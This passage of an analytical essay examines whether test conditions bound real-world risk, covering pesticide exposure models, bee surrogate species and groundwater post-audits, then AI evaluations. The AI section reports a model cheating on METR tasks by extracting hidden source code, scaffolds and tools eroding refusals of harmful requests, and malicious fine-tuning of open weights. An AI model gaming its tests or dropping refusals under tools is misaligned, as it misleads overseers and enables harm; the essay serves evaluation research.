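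The objection about other sources is harder to settle. Schriever and colleagues do not give the number of exceedances among the 17 accepted measurements. If all 17 are among the 24 EU water measurements, between one and eight of them (6% to 47%) exceeded the prediction. Seventeen measurements are also too few to confirm the 10% target. Even if none had exceeded its prediction, the upper limit on the true rate would be 16%, with 95% confidence. Getting that limit below 10% would take 29 independent measurements without an exceedance. The reanalysis can therefore weaken the case against the models but can't show that they are protective.

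Misuse by farmers is another possible explanation. Knäbel and colleagues answer that step 3 assumes no unsprayed strips, so farmers who ignore the strips can't cause an exceedance at that step. They conclude that misuse could explain at most 8 percentage points of the exceedances at step 4, the difference between the rates at step 4 (31%) and step 3 (23%). This conclusion is too strong because it accounts for only one kind of misuse. Spraying too much or rinsing a sprayer into a drain could also push a stream above the step 3 prediction, and Knäbel and colleagues concede this for excessive doses.

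Defenders of the scenarios can also point to a weakness in the step 4 comparison. Its predictions assume that farmers leave the protective strips described in European or American registration documents or on product labels, but some of the farmers whose streams were sampled, especially those in Argentina and South Africa, may never have had to leave them.

Schriever and colleagues give most weight to point sources, such as farmyards and sewage works, rather than to pesticide spreading from fields. They cite an estimate that sources other than fields contribute 65% to 95% of the total pesticide load in some important German rivers. A total load doesn't show what causes a brief peak in a small stream, though heavy rain can wash pesticide from farmyards as well as fields. They also cite a study that found signs of wastewater at 32 of 44 German stream sites, including some that researchers had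 thought largely free of it. This makes it plausible that some of the exceedances did not come from fields, but doesn't show how many.

Whether such exceedances count against FOCUS depends on what it is supposed to bound. If it is meant to bound only the pesticide that reaches water from correctly treated fields, leaks from farmyards don't refute it. Schriever and colleagues are also right that stricter field models would not stop those leaks. But fish are exposed to pesticide from every source. The deployment configuration includes the users and how they handle the product, and FOCUS gives no upper limit for streams where careless handling or wastewater adds to the pesticide from fields.

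Schriever and colleagues point out that a 90th-percentile prediction should sometimes be too low. That could explain an exceedance rate of 10%, but not 23%. For a more recent German monitoring campaign, they report that the highest measurement exceeded the prediction for 13 of 16 substances, but fewer than 6% of samples exceeded it. They conclude that the predictions covered more than 90% of the situations.

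The percentage of samples that exceed the prediction is a weak test of a model that predicts peaks. Suppose researchers sample a stream 20 times in a season and one sample exceeds the predicted peak. Only 5% of the samples were too high, but the model underestimated the season's peak. If this happened in every stream, the model would be wrong about all of them and still pass the test. To check the 90th-percentile claim, researchers would need to sample often enough to catch the peaks, then count how many streams had a peak above the prediction.

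### EFSA's repair action

Bach and Hollis, who had rejected most of the field studies, also faulted FOCUS for simulating only 12 or 16 months, which made its predictions depend on the weather in a single year. The European Commission later asked EFSA, the EU's food safety authority, to correct this and some other problems. *Scientific report of EFSA on the 'repair action'* (Adriaanse, Boivin and colleagues, 2020) describes the result.

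The repaired scenarios run for 20 years, after six years in which persistent substances can build up in soil and sediment. The models calculate the highest concentration in each of the 20 years, and regulators choose a percentile of those annual peaks as the prediction. About ten of the 20 simulated years have a higher peak than the prediction if regulators choose the 50th percentile, and about two do if they choose the 90th.

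EFSA's working group treated these as the lowest and highest reasonable choices and left the decision to the officials who manage the risk. It noted that the original scheme had selected a year of average wetness, but that a percentile near the 90th would be closer to what the scheme's designers had intended overall. The old predictions could therefore combine conservative assumptions about the field with ordinary weather.

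How the new predictions compare with the old ones depends on the percentile used, and the choice can matter a great deal where most of the pesticide arrives through drainage or runoff. At the 50th percentile, the new predictions are closer to the old scheme's average and lower predictions. At the 90th, they are high enough to cover the old ones in most cases. Adriaanse and colleagues conclude that the new peaks are generally in the range of the old ones but depend much less on the exact date of spraying. The date mattered more in the old models because heavy rain shortly after spraying can wash a large share of the pesticide into the water.

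Step 2 is supposed to be stricter than step 3, so that a product that passes step 2 can safely skip step 3. Adriaanse and colleagues warn that, after the repair, step 2 does not necessarily cover the new step 3 results, and they recommend revising steps 1 and 2. Otherwise, a product could pass step 2 and never be given the step 3 test it would fail.

The working group found that neither the old nor the repaired scenarios give conservative predictions for sediment, because they assume sediment with little organic matter for the pesticide to stick to. This fits the 2012 comparison, in which the models did worse for sediment than for water at steps 3 and 4. The group recommended a separate set of scenarios for sediment.

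A scenario can also be conservative for one kind of water and not for another. Ockleford, Adriaanse and colleagues (2018), in *Scientific Opinion on the state of the science on pesticide risk assessment*, compared the standard FOCUS pond with ponds in Spain, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, including ponds where amphibians live. The most vulnerable tenth of the real ponds were significantly smaller than the standard pond. The same amount of pesticide produces a higher concentration in less water, so the standard pond does not give an upper limit on the concentrations that frogs and newts are exposed to in the smallest ponds.

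### Newer comparisons in water and soil

Scharlach and colleagues also tested steps 1 to 3 of FOCUS, using the older scenarios. Their data covered 36 substances in samples triggered by rising water levels, from a campaign on 124 sections of German streams in 2018 and 2019. The complaint about foreign data doesn't apply here, but the one about wastewater does, since Schriever and colleagues discuss the same campaign.

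| FOCUS step | Prediction below the 90th-percentile measurement | Prediction below the highest measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 0 of 36 | 0 of 36 |
| Step 2 | 0 of 36 | 4 of 36 |
| Step 3 | 1 of 36 | 7 of 36 |

The two studies counted different things, so although the first column looks far better for the models than the 2012 study did, the results aren't directly comparable. Knäbel and colleagues compared each measured peak with its own prediction, whereas Scharlach and colleagues compared one summary figure per substance, and the 90th percentile leaves out the highest tenth of the measurements. The second column can overstate how often the models failed, because a single extreme stream is enough to make a substance count as an exceedance. Neither column gives the share of streams where the peak was above the prediction.

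The inputs also differed from a regulator's. Scharlach and colleagues lacked spraying records for these streams, so they used average doses from German farms and assumed a single application. Regulators assess the use that the manufacturer has applied for, which may involve higher doses and several treatments, so their predictions would probably be higher. The researchers also left out samples in which the concentration was too low to measure reliably, which raised the 90th percentile. Still, both the 2026 results and the earlier ones show that protection declines from step 1 to step 3 as the models become more detailed.

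In soil, the outcome again depended on which prediction researchers used. In *Pesticide Residues in Organic and Conventional Agricultural Soils across Europe*, Knuth, Gai and colleagues (2024) used farmers' spraying records for 63 fields to calculate the concentration that each recorded use should have left on the day of sampling. The measured concentration was higher than calculated in 54 of 207 cases, or 26%. Schriever and colleagues cite a comparison of 317 soil samples with the predictions from EU approvals, in which at most three substances exceeded the predictions, and only slightly and occasionally.

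The approval predictions assume a standard use under unfavourable conditions, while Knuth and colleagues used the actual doses and dates. Their calculation was still cautious because it used the slowest breakdown seen in field studies, where such data existed. The study's main weakness is that nobody sampled the soil before the season. In fields with spraying records, 79% of the substances found were ones the farmer had not applied that season, so leftovers from earlier years or drift from neighbouring fields could explain some of the 54 exceedances. Knuth and colleagues acknowledge that they had no earlier records for the fields, so they can't tell how often the model underestimated what remained from that season's spraying and how often the soil already contained the pesticide.

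## What do stand-in species and groundwater models show about substitution?

Regulators compare a pesticide's predicted concentration with what animals can tolerate, which they estimate by testing a few species in place of many. For bees, they usually test the honeybee. For some insecticides, the dose that kills honeybees is a fairly good guide to the dose that kills other bees, but it doesn't show whether wild bees will keep breeding beside a treated field. Groundwater models have a similar weakness, because a simulated aquifer can match years of measurements even if the modellers have misunderstood the site.

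### Lethal doses for honeybees and other bees

The US Environmental Protection Agency treats the honeybee as a surrogate for all bees (Farruggia, Garber and colleagues, 2022, *A retrospective analysis of honey bee (Apis mellifera) pesticide toxicity data*). The standard measure of toxicity is the median lethal dose, the amount that kills half of the animals tested. A lower dose means a more sensitive species.

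Evidence about bees other than the honeybee is limited. *The environmental risks of neonicotinoid pesticides* describes a meta-analysis by Arena and Sgolastra that pooled 150 cases from 47 studies. It covered 53 pesticides but only 18 bee species besides the honeybee, and Europe alone has about 2,000 bee species.

The best-studied insecticides are the neonicotinoids, which plants take up and carry into their pollen and nectar. *An update of the Worldwide Integrated Assessment (WIA) on systemic insecticides* concludes that they kill wild bees about as easily as honeybees, or slightly less easily, and that the honeybee is probably a reasonable proxy for direct sensitivity. It also warns that some groups of species may differ consistently from the rest. Most European wild bees are smaller than honeybees, so the same few nanograms might harm them more, and some swallow pollen to carry it home,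 which could greatly increase their exposure.

The honeybee's relative sensitivity varies widely across other insecticides. *Is Osmia bicornis an adequate regulatory surrogate?* reports that the lethal dose of zeta-cypermethrin applied to the body was 65 times higher for the red mason bee, a solitary species, than for the honeybee. For the related compound alpha-cypermethrin, it was less than three times higher. *Assessing the acute toxicity of insecticides to the buff-tailed bumblebee* notes that some pesticides are more toxic to bumblebees than to honeybees. The honeybee is therefore not a conservative proxy for every substance, so regulators need a safety margin.

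For the insecticide dimethoate, a tenfold margin below the honeybee's median lethal dose looks sufficient to protect more sensitive bee species. *Interspecific sensitivity of bees towards dimethoate and implications for environmental risk assessment* compared five wild European species and estimated that 0.08 micrograms per bee, with a lower limit of 0.02, would reach the median lethal dose of the most sensitive 5% of bee species. The honeybee's median lethal dose of 0.111 micrograms is too high to protect those species, but a tenth of it, 0.011 micrograms, is below even the lower limit. However, the estimate extrapolates from five species to all the others.

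Regulators can also test a second species, but this helps only if that species is sensitive to chemicals the first one tolerates. Female red mason bees were among the species most resistant to dimethoate, both per bee and per gram of body weight, so testing them would have added little protection. Schriever and colleagues, industry scientists who defend the European system, give a more successful example from aquatic testing. The water flea *Daphnia magna*, the usual test species for aquatic invertebrates, is insensitive to neonicotinoids, so for about 20 years the EU has required tests of such insecticides on additional species, such as midge larvae. Schriever and colleagues argue that safety factors cover the remaining differences between species.

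### From a single bee to a population

*Review of field and monitoring studies* describes a field experiment in Sweden by Rundlöf and colleagues, who used eight pairs of fields with spring-sown oilseed rape. In each pair, they randomly chose one field for seeds treated with clothianidin, a neonicotinoid, and a second insecticide. The other field had seeds without insecticide. They concluded that the treatment reduced the density of wild bees, both bumblebees and solitary species.

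A lower count could mean that bees died, bred less or fed elsewhere. However, a later paper on the same fields, *Field-level clothianidin exposure affects bumblebees but generally not their pathogens*, reports effects on the bumblebees themselves.

The nectar contained 6.7 to 16 nanograms of clothianidin per gram. A honeybee's median lethal dose by mouth is 3.8 nanograms, the amount in 0.24 to 0.57 grams of this nectar. A red mason bee weighs only about 0.09 grams, so it is unlikely to drink that much in one meal. But oilseed rape flowers for weeks, and a single-dose test doesn't show how smaller doses over that time affect a bee's ability to find food and raise offspring.

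Species also differ in how well they can withstand the deaths of individuals. A honeybee colony has tens of thousands of workers and can replace many that die, but a female red mason bee builds and stocks her nest alone, and if she dies early, no other bee finishes it. A thriving honeybee colony beside a treated field would therefore be weak evidence that solitary bees there were safe, even if individual honeybees were more sensitive to the poison.

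A large field study in northern Germany found no harm from clothianidin to honeybees, bumblebees or red mason bees. Researchers placed bees at six locations in each of two 65-square-kilometre areas, one treated and one untreated. *Large-scale monitoring of effects of clothianidin-dressed oilseed rape seeds on pollinating insects* (Peters, Gao and Zumkier, 2016) covers the red mason bees, with 1,500 cocoons at each location. *Large-scale monitoring of effects of clothianidin-dressed OSR seeds on pollinating insects* (Sterk, Peters and colleagues, 2016) covers the bumblebees, with ten hives at each location.

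These are large numbers of bees, but all the treated locations were in one landscape and all the untreated ones in another, so any other difference between the two landscapes could have hidden an effect. The Swedish experiment had fewer bees but eight separate comparisons.

The German study also used rape sown in autumn rather than spring, though both studies treated the seed with 10 grams of clothianidin per kilogram. A study of such winter rape, cited in *Review of field and monitoring studies*, found at most 1.1 nanograms of clothianidin per gram of nectar, six to fifteen times less than in the Swedish fields. If the German nectar was similar, the German study tested a lower exposure than spring rape produces and couldn't give an upper limit on the harm from spring rape.

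Long-term records from England fit the Swedish result better. *Impacts of neonicotinoid use on long-term population changes in wild bees* analysed 62 species and found that those feeding on oilseed rape persisted less well where neonicotinoid exposure was higher. The estimated effect on these species was three times as large as on others, though the losses were typically small. These are correlations, so something else about rape-growing areas may explain part of the pattern.

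The assessors wrongly assumed that a dose low enough to spare individual bees would also protect wild populations. Even varying the lethal doses a hundredfold in a sensitivity analysis would not have revealed this error, because the calculation did not include nesting or breeding. Assessors would first have had to add those processes. The difference between winter and spring oilseed rape is easier to handle because the concentration in nectar is an ordinary input. Varying it tenfold would have shown that the German result might not carry over.

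### Checks of past groundwater predictions

Hydrogeologists base a groundwater model on a conceptual model, which describes a site's rock layers, how they connect, and where water enters and leaves. They then calibrate the groundwater model by adjusting its values until it reproduces past measurements, such as water levels in wells. A regulator who relies on the model's predictions is using a simulated aquifer, fitted to past data, as a proxy for the real aquifer in the future. For a radioactive waste repository, those predictions can extend 10,000 years.

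In a post-audit, researchers compare a model's old predictions with what happened. *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* (Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz, 1994) cites a review of five post-audits, in which no model had predicted the future accurately. Typically, either the conceptual model was wrong or the modellers had not foreseen a later change at the site. In several cases, they had calibrated the model on a period too short to show the full range of natural conditions.

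Five studies is a small sample. Even if models were accurate 45% of the time, all five would fail about one time in twenty. The review also judged the predictions as estimates, so some of the inaccurate ones may still have been valid upper limits.

In *The conceptualization model problem*, Bredehoeft (2005) estimates, on limited evidence, that new data invalidate the prevailing conceptual model in 20–30% of model analyses. He calls such an event a "surprise". Calibration is a poor defence because a wrong or incomplete conceptual model can often be calibrated adequately (Bredehoeft 2003, *From Models to Performance Assessment*).

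This matters for any stated confidence level. Suppose a modeller claims, with 95% confidence, that contamination will stay below some limit, and that this confidence is justified if the conceptual model is right. If there is a 25% chance that the conceptual model is wrong, and nothing is known about the limit in that case, the guaranteed confidence is

0.75 × 0.95 ≈ 71%

With Bredehoeft's range of 20–30%, it is between 67% and 76%. The true figure may be higher, because a prediction can be correct even when the conceptual model behind it is wrong.

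The designers of a motorway at Silkeborg in Denmark used a model to predict how much water builders would have to pump out to lower the water table. After excavation exposed the ground, researchers revised the geology in the model. *Post audit of groundwater model predictions under changing conditions* (2023) reports that the original prediction was close to the volume actually pumped, but that the original model's stated uncertainty was too small. A bound based on that uncertainty would have been too narrow.

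A preprint by Gupta and Peterson (2026), *Advancing identification of drivers of groundwater head change*, shows why a good fit to past data can mislead. They modelled water levels in 92 wells in western India from climate data alone, although farmers there pump heavily. Different combinations of weather and pumping can produce similar water levels, so a model without pumping may fit a well where pumping is the main influence. Gupta and Peterson therefore also tested predictions two to eight years ahead, and classed 37–51% of the wells as dominated by climate, depending on the prediction period.

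### The debate over verification

Oreskes and colleagues argue that nobody can verify a model of a natural system, in the sense of showing that it is true. Proof is possible only in a closed system, such as mathematics, where every component is known. A groundwater model depends on incomplete measurements and on assumptions about the rock, any of which may be wrong.

A model can agree with observations and still be wrong. Suppose a model predicts that a well will stay clean because the surrounding rock is nearly watertight. If the well is clean after ten years, the rock may be watertight, or the contamination may take twenty years to arrive. Two errors can also cancel out, as probably happened in the pesticide models. Small errors that make no difference over the measured period can grow large over a much longer one.

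On this view, observations can still confirm a model, in the sense of making it more probable. More observations, and more varied ones, give stronger support. Oreskes and colleagues think models are most useful for challenging existing ideas and for guiding further research, including through sensitivity analysis. Where public safety is at stake, they want modellers to show how closely the model corresponds to the real site and where that correspondence ends.

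Konikow and Bredehoeft (1992), in *Ground-water models cannot be validated*, argued that researchers can test and invalidate such models but never validate them. De Marsily and colleagues replied for the modellers in the same year. As Andréassian (2022) recounts in *On the (im)possible validation of hydrogeological models*, they pointed out that nobody seriously disputes the two principles behind the models, conservation of mass and Darcy's law, which relates the flow of water through the ground to differences in pressure and height. The layout of the site and the values of its properties remain uncertain. Modellers can test those by predicting data that they did not use for calibration, which can justify more confidence but not certainty.

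Much of this dispute was about the word "valid". Konikow and Bredehoeft answered that calling a model valid misleads the public, but they agreed that post-audits are useful. In *Office of Ground Water Technical Memorandum No. 93.04* (1993), the US Geological Survey told its staff to adopt their vocabulary, while noting that changing the terms does not alter how much confidence a model deserves.

For a bound, it matters more how different the test conditions are from those of use. The hydrologist Vit Klemeš proposed four increasingly difficult tests in 1986, which Andréassian describes. Modellers calibrate on one set of data and then predict:

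1. another period at the same place;
2. a neighbouring catchment (the land that drains into one river);
3. a period with a contrasting climate, such as a dry one after calibration on a wet one;
4. a neighbouring catchment in a contrasting period.

The last three tests directly measure how well a model performs under a substitution. Klemeš later told Andréassian that he had expected modellers, especially those with a product to sell, to avoid these tests because they knew their models would fail.

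No such test can cover 10,000 years, so assessors at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, a repository for radioactive waste in New Mexico, had to rely on calculations. *Dealing with Uncertainties in Geological Prediction for Radioactive Waste Repositories* defends their approach. Some scenarios looked catastrophic at first, but none led to unacceptable radiation doses in a detailed probabilistic analysis. The worst scenario involved future generations accidentally drilling into the waste.

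That is useful evidence about the scenarios the assessors analysed, but it depends on the conceptual models behind the calculations. A report by the US National Academies listed several alternative models that still needed evaluation. In one, waste leaked into rock layers shallower than the one the assessors had focused on. Another included vertical fracture zones, which could give water a faster route.

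When groundwater predictions failed, the modellers had usually used the wrong conceptual model of the site or wrongly assumed that future conditions would resemble past ones. Varying the permeability of a rock layer does not reveal a fracture that the model leaves out. A sensitivity analysis can help if modellers also vary the conceptual model, and *Hydrogeological conceptual model building and testing* describes this as a common way to study the uncertainty. But *A review of conceptual model uncertainty in groundwater research* finds that groundwater researchers rarely define competing hypotheses and test them with models. Changes in future conditions are easier to include, because modellers can simulate heavier pumping or a drier climate without knowing whether either will occur.

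The list may still omit the true picture. Assessors can sometimes use a dominance argument that holds even if it does. For example, they could assume that the rock gives no protection and that all the dissolved waste reaches a drinking-water well at once. An undiscovered fracture could not make the resulting dose worse, so if that dose were acceptable, they would not need to know whether such a fracture existed. If the dose were too high, the safety claim would depend on the rock, and the assessors would need evidence about it.

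## How much do AI evaluation results change when the configuration changes?

AI evaluators can change one component of a configuration and rerun the test. For example, they can keep the model and swap its scaffold, or keep both and change the scoring rule. In comparisons published in 2025 and 2026, changing one component had effects ranging from none to a roughly hundredfold rise in measured risk. Some of these comparisons measure a model's ability, and others measure how often it does something harmful.

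### Scaffold

A model's score can depend heavily on its scaffold. One example comes from ARC-AGI-3, a test of general ability, not safety, in which a model has to work out unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which makes the test, ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on it in two scaffolds. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model's best score was 62.7% in one scaffold and 99.9% in the other.

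The two scaffolds differ in what the model can remember. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes down. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI built for its own models, keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and condenses long conversations.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had explained the problem in July, using the older model GPT-5.6 Sol. The official scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the record of a game passed 175,000 characters, the scaffold also dropped the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the old material, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize also found a large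 gap in its own runs with Astra.

ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies under the same conditions. The Provider Adapter is closer to the deployment configuration, because OpenAI uses both settings in ChatGPT and Codex. If the games tested a dangerous ability, the Standard result would understate the risk of the deployed model.

Readers can also mistake a change of scaffold for progress between models. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many people compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% in that harness. The improvement was therefore eightfold when both models used the same harness, but the mixed comparison made it look almost thirteenfold.

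ARC Prize also varied the reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model thinks before it acts:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Changing the reasoning effort moved the score by 45 points in the Standard harness and by about three in the Provider Adapter, so testers who measured its effect in one scaffold would be badly wrong about the other. Low effort also scored worse than no reasoning at all. If a low score were the danger and testers tried only "none" and "medium", they would conclude by bracketing that no setting in between would score below 35.2%, and they would miss the 17.5% at "low".

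Scaffolds also affect how often a model gives harmful answers. Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026), in *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, put 50 harmful chemistry requests to four GPT models, first without a scaffold and then inside five scaffolds that other researchers had built for scientific work. They tried each request three times and counted it as answered if any attempt produced a harmful answer.

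When asked directly, GPT-5.2 on its own answered one of 50 requests (2%). It answered 20%, 24% and 72% in three of the scaffolds, and still 2% in a fourth, STELLA. Across all 20 pairings of model and scaffold, the rate rose in ten, stayed the same in six and fell by one request in four. The latest model in the series, GPT-6 Luna, did not get worse in any scaffold when asked directly, but it did when the researchers disguised the requests.

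Lee and colleagues used an AI model as the judge, and they call for experts to check whether the harmful answers were correct. They also don't know which parts of the scaffolds caused the changes, so a company that builds a sixth scaffold can't use these results to predict whether its own will behave like STELLA or like the one that reached 72%.

### Scoring rule

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, measures ability as a "time horizon", the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in June 2026 and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same scaffold. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using strategies that the task forbids, instead of solving the task as intended. In one case, the model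 extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

The time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR counted these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

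Each rule for scoring attempts in which the model cheated can mislead. Counting them as failures denies the model credit for tasks it might have solved honestly, and counting them as successes gives it credit for tasks it never solved. Discarding them left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

The highest figure, 270 hours, is well beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks, so it is not a reliable upper limit, though a cautious assessor might choose it. The interval for the middle figure extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It relied on the long-term trend and on other test results from OpenAI when it concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research.

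The same problem could affect the coding company's measured failure rate of 0.5%. If the assistant passed some tasks by finding the expected answers, and the grader counted those as successes, the true failure rate was higher. METR also believes the wording of tasks and prompts can influence how often a model cheats, so the effect of the scoring rule may change with the instructions.

### Computing budget

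Testers usually limit the number of tokens, or fragments of text, that an AI agent can read and write during a task. For its paper *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) worked with the security company Irregular and gave models up to 50 million tokens for each attempt at a hacking task. The models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million.

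The effect on time horizons is larger. AISI's *More compute, more capability* defines the horizon as the length of hacking task that a model completes 80% of the time, which is stricter than METR's definition. For the best recent models, raising the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million increased the horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. The estimated rate of progress across models released over the past year was also about 60% higher at the larger budget, because newer models made better use of the extra tokens.

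Token limits reduce performance most on long tasks. AISI estimates that an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, and millions on one that takes an hour. A budget large enough for a full attempt at a short task can therefore run out partway through a long one. In one simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, no model succeeded with fewer than 30 million tokens.

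AISI describes a score as a lower bound if it was still rising when the test stopped, but a claim that a model is too weak to be dangerous requires an upper bound. Attackers could also easily afford the larger budget. At 50 million tokens, the average run cost AISI about $10, and the most expensive cost less than $60.

AISI has kept a limit of 2.5 million tokens in one of its test suites because, without it, the models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a time horizon. The limit makes models comparable, but AISI acknowledges that the results understate what they can do. A measurement that is useful for tracking progress may therefore be unsuitable for a safety claim about any one model.

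Testers can get closer to an upper limit by raising the token budget until the score stops rising. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, every model's score levelled off within its usual budget. AISI thinks that extra tokens help most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code. In AISI's simulated network attacks, however, models were still making progress at the largest budget, 100 million tokens. Testers also can't tell from where one model's score levels off where the next model's will.

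Larger token budgets also improved performance outside hacking. In AISI's later study, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on two software benchmarks by about 25%. AISI's first study had cited evidence from METR that continued gains might not hold for all software tasks.

More reasoning can also make a model perform worse. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports scores for two publicly downloadable OpenAI models at three levels of reasoning effort. On a test of airline customer service, the smaller model scored 32.0% at low effort, 42.6% at medium and 38.0% at high. The drop from medium to high is small and may be partly chance, but testers who ran only high effort, assuming it would show the model's maximum ability, would have missed the higher score.

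### Tools

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests and often test this in chat. Several studies have tested whether a model that refuses in chat also refuses when it has tools to carry out the request.

*Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues, 2026) tested eight downloadable models on the same harmful requests, both in conversation and with tools the models were instructed to use. Every model refused less often with tools, by 15.5 to 84.4 percentage points. Llama-3.1-8B refused 94.1% of the requests in conversation but 9.6% with tools.

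The researchers made the change in steps, which shows where the fall in refusal came from. Telling a model that it was an agent, without giving it any tools, had little consistent effect. When they made the tools available but told the model to answer in ordinary conversation, refusal fell by 8.5 to 54.5 points. Instructing the model to act lowered it further. Adding a tool can therefore change how often a model refuses, even if the company tells the model not to use it.

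The two forms also needed different scoring rules. Rodríguez and colleagues used another AI model to judge the conversations, but for the tool version they checked whether the tested model had called the relevant tool. The change in scoring may explain some of the 84-point fall, but it is unlikely to explain all of it.

In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested five models in finance, healthcare, education and law. They defined 20 forbidden actions in advance so that a program could detect them. With tools available, 10% to 52% of the requests that a model had refused in chat led to an unsafe action.

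That measure counts only the requests where the outcome got worse. In chat, Command R failed to refuse a third of the harmful requests, but with tools it took an unsafe action on only 11%. It rarely used its tools, but whenever it used one after a harmful request, the action was unsafe. Three of the five models failed to refuse a larger share of requests in chat than they acted on unsafely with tools. The other two showed the opposite pattern, and Qwen3-14B took an unsafe action on 54% of requests after failing to refuse only 25% in chat. Chat results would have given an upper limit on the rate of unsafe actions for some of the models, but nobody could have known which ones without testing the models with tools.

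Failing to refuse is also a different outcome from taking a forbidden action, since a model may give harmful advice without ever using its tools. Gupta and colleagues also named specific tools in the prompts for the tool version but not in those for the chat version, so the wording may account for part of the effect.

Letting a model look things up can weaken its refusals, even if the model takes no action. *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (2025) compared models with and without this ability, and those with it refused less often on all four benchmarks. Adding safety instructions recovered only part of the loss. This study is the closest to the coding company's situation, because web access is one of the two differences between the company's tests and its deployment.

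A simplified test can make a model look less safe than it is. *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients* (2026) examined agents that operate a phone. Some began a harmful task and refused only partway through, so refusal rates were much higher over a full run than at the first step. A test of the first step alone would have overstated how often these agents complete a harmful task. It also would not have reliably shown how much harm they do, because an agent that stops partway may already have sent a message or bought something.

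### Instructions

The system prompt is the easiest part of a configuration to change, and a customer can rewrite it in a minute. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested how much its wording matters. They gave six leading models tools that could reach sensitive data, then used prompts designed to get the models to take forbidden actions. One system prompt was neutral, another added safety rules, and a third encouraged the model to use its tools. The table gives the share of runs in which the model attempted a forbidden action.

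| Model | Safety rules | Neutral | Tools encouraged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5% | 20% | 26% |
| GPT-5.2 | 27% | 69% | 84% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 43% | 67% | 76% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 36% | 70% | 75% |
| GLM-4.7 | 40% | 77% | 85% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 62% | 79% | 50% |

Claude's failure rate varied the least with its instructions, by 21 percentage points, and GPT-5.2's varied the most, by 57. In relative terms, though, Claude's rate rose more, increasing fivefold from the safest prompt to the least safe, while GPT-5.2's roughly tripled. The relative increase matters more to a company that starts from a failure rate near zero, so a model that looks stable in percentage points may still exceed a low limit.

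Cartagena and Teixeira found that DeepSeek attempted fewer forbidden actions when the prompt encouraged it to use tools. It made fewer tool calls of every kind, which they could not explain. For three of the five models that Gupta and colleagues tested, a smaller share of refused requests turned into unsafe actions under an encouraging prompt than under a neutral one. A dominance argument that treated encouragement to use tools as the harsher condition would have been wrong about these models.

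Differences in tool use also explain much of the difference between models. Under the neutral prompt, the share of runs without a forbidden action ranged from 21% to 80% across models, but only from 11% to 24% among runs in which the model used at least one tool. Claude's good result came largely from runs in which it used no tools. That protection could disappear if a customer's ordinary work requires tools on every task.

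### Fine-tuning and new versions

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone can train it further. Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI therefore tested what a skilled attacker might achieve by doing so. For *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained versions of the larger gpt-oss model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking.

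The effect of changing the configuration depended on the field. On one set of questions about biological threats, the ordinary model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version scored above the human expert level of about 20%. On professional-level hacking exercises, any gain was within the margin of error. In simulated networks, every version scored 0% unless it received hints.

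OpenAI compared these results with o3, an older model it had already judged to be below its "High" level of dangerous capability. The fine-tuned versions scored below o3 on all of OpenAI's own tests except one biology test, where they scored one point higher. On four outside biology tests, they did about as well as o3 on average. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*, OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that the model did not reach the High level in either field.

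This is a dominance argument. The proxy is the most dangerous version OpenAI could make, and it stands in for anything an attacker could make. The argument fails if an attacker makes a more dangerous version, and Wallace and colleagues name several ways their own may have fallen short, including small training datasets and simple scaffolds. They tried other methods of raising the hacking scores, and none added more than four percentage points. But OpenAI can't recall downloaded weights, so the limit on risk also has to hold for scaffolds that didn't exist in 2025.

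Developers also replace their models every few months, so an assessment of one version may have to cover the next. After testing GPT-5, METR judged that further small improvements to similar models were unlikely to create serious risks from automated AI research or from a model copying itself beyond human control. It later tested a successor, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and measured a time horizon of 2 hours and 42 minutes, in line with the existing trend. METR also saw no change in the model's design, training incentives or access that was critical to the risk. Its judgement held for this successor, but METR could confirm that only by testing the model.

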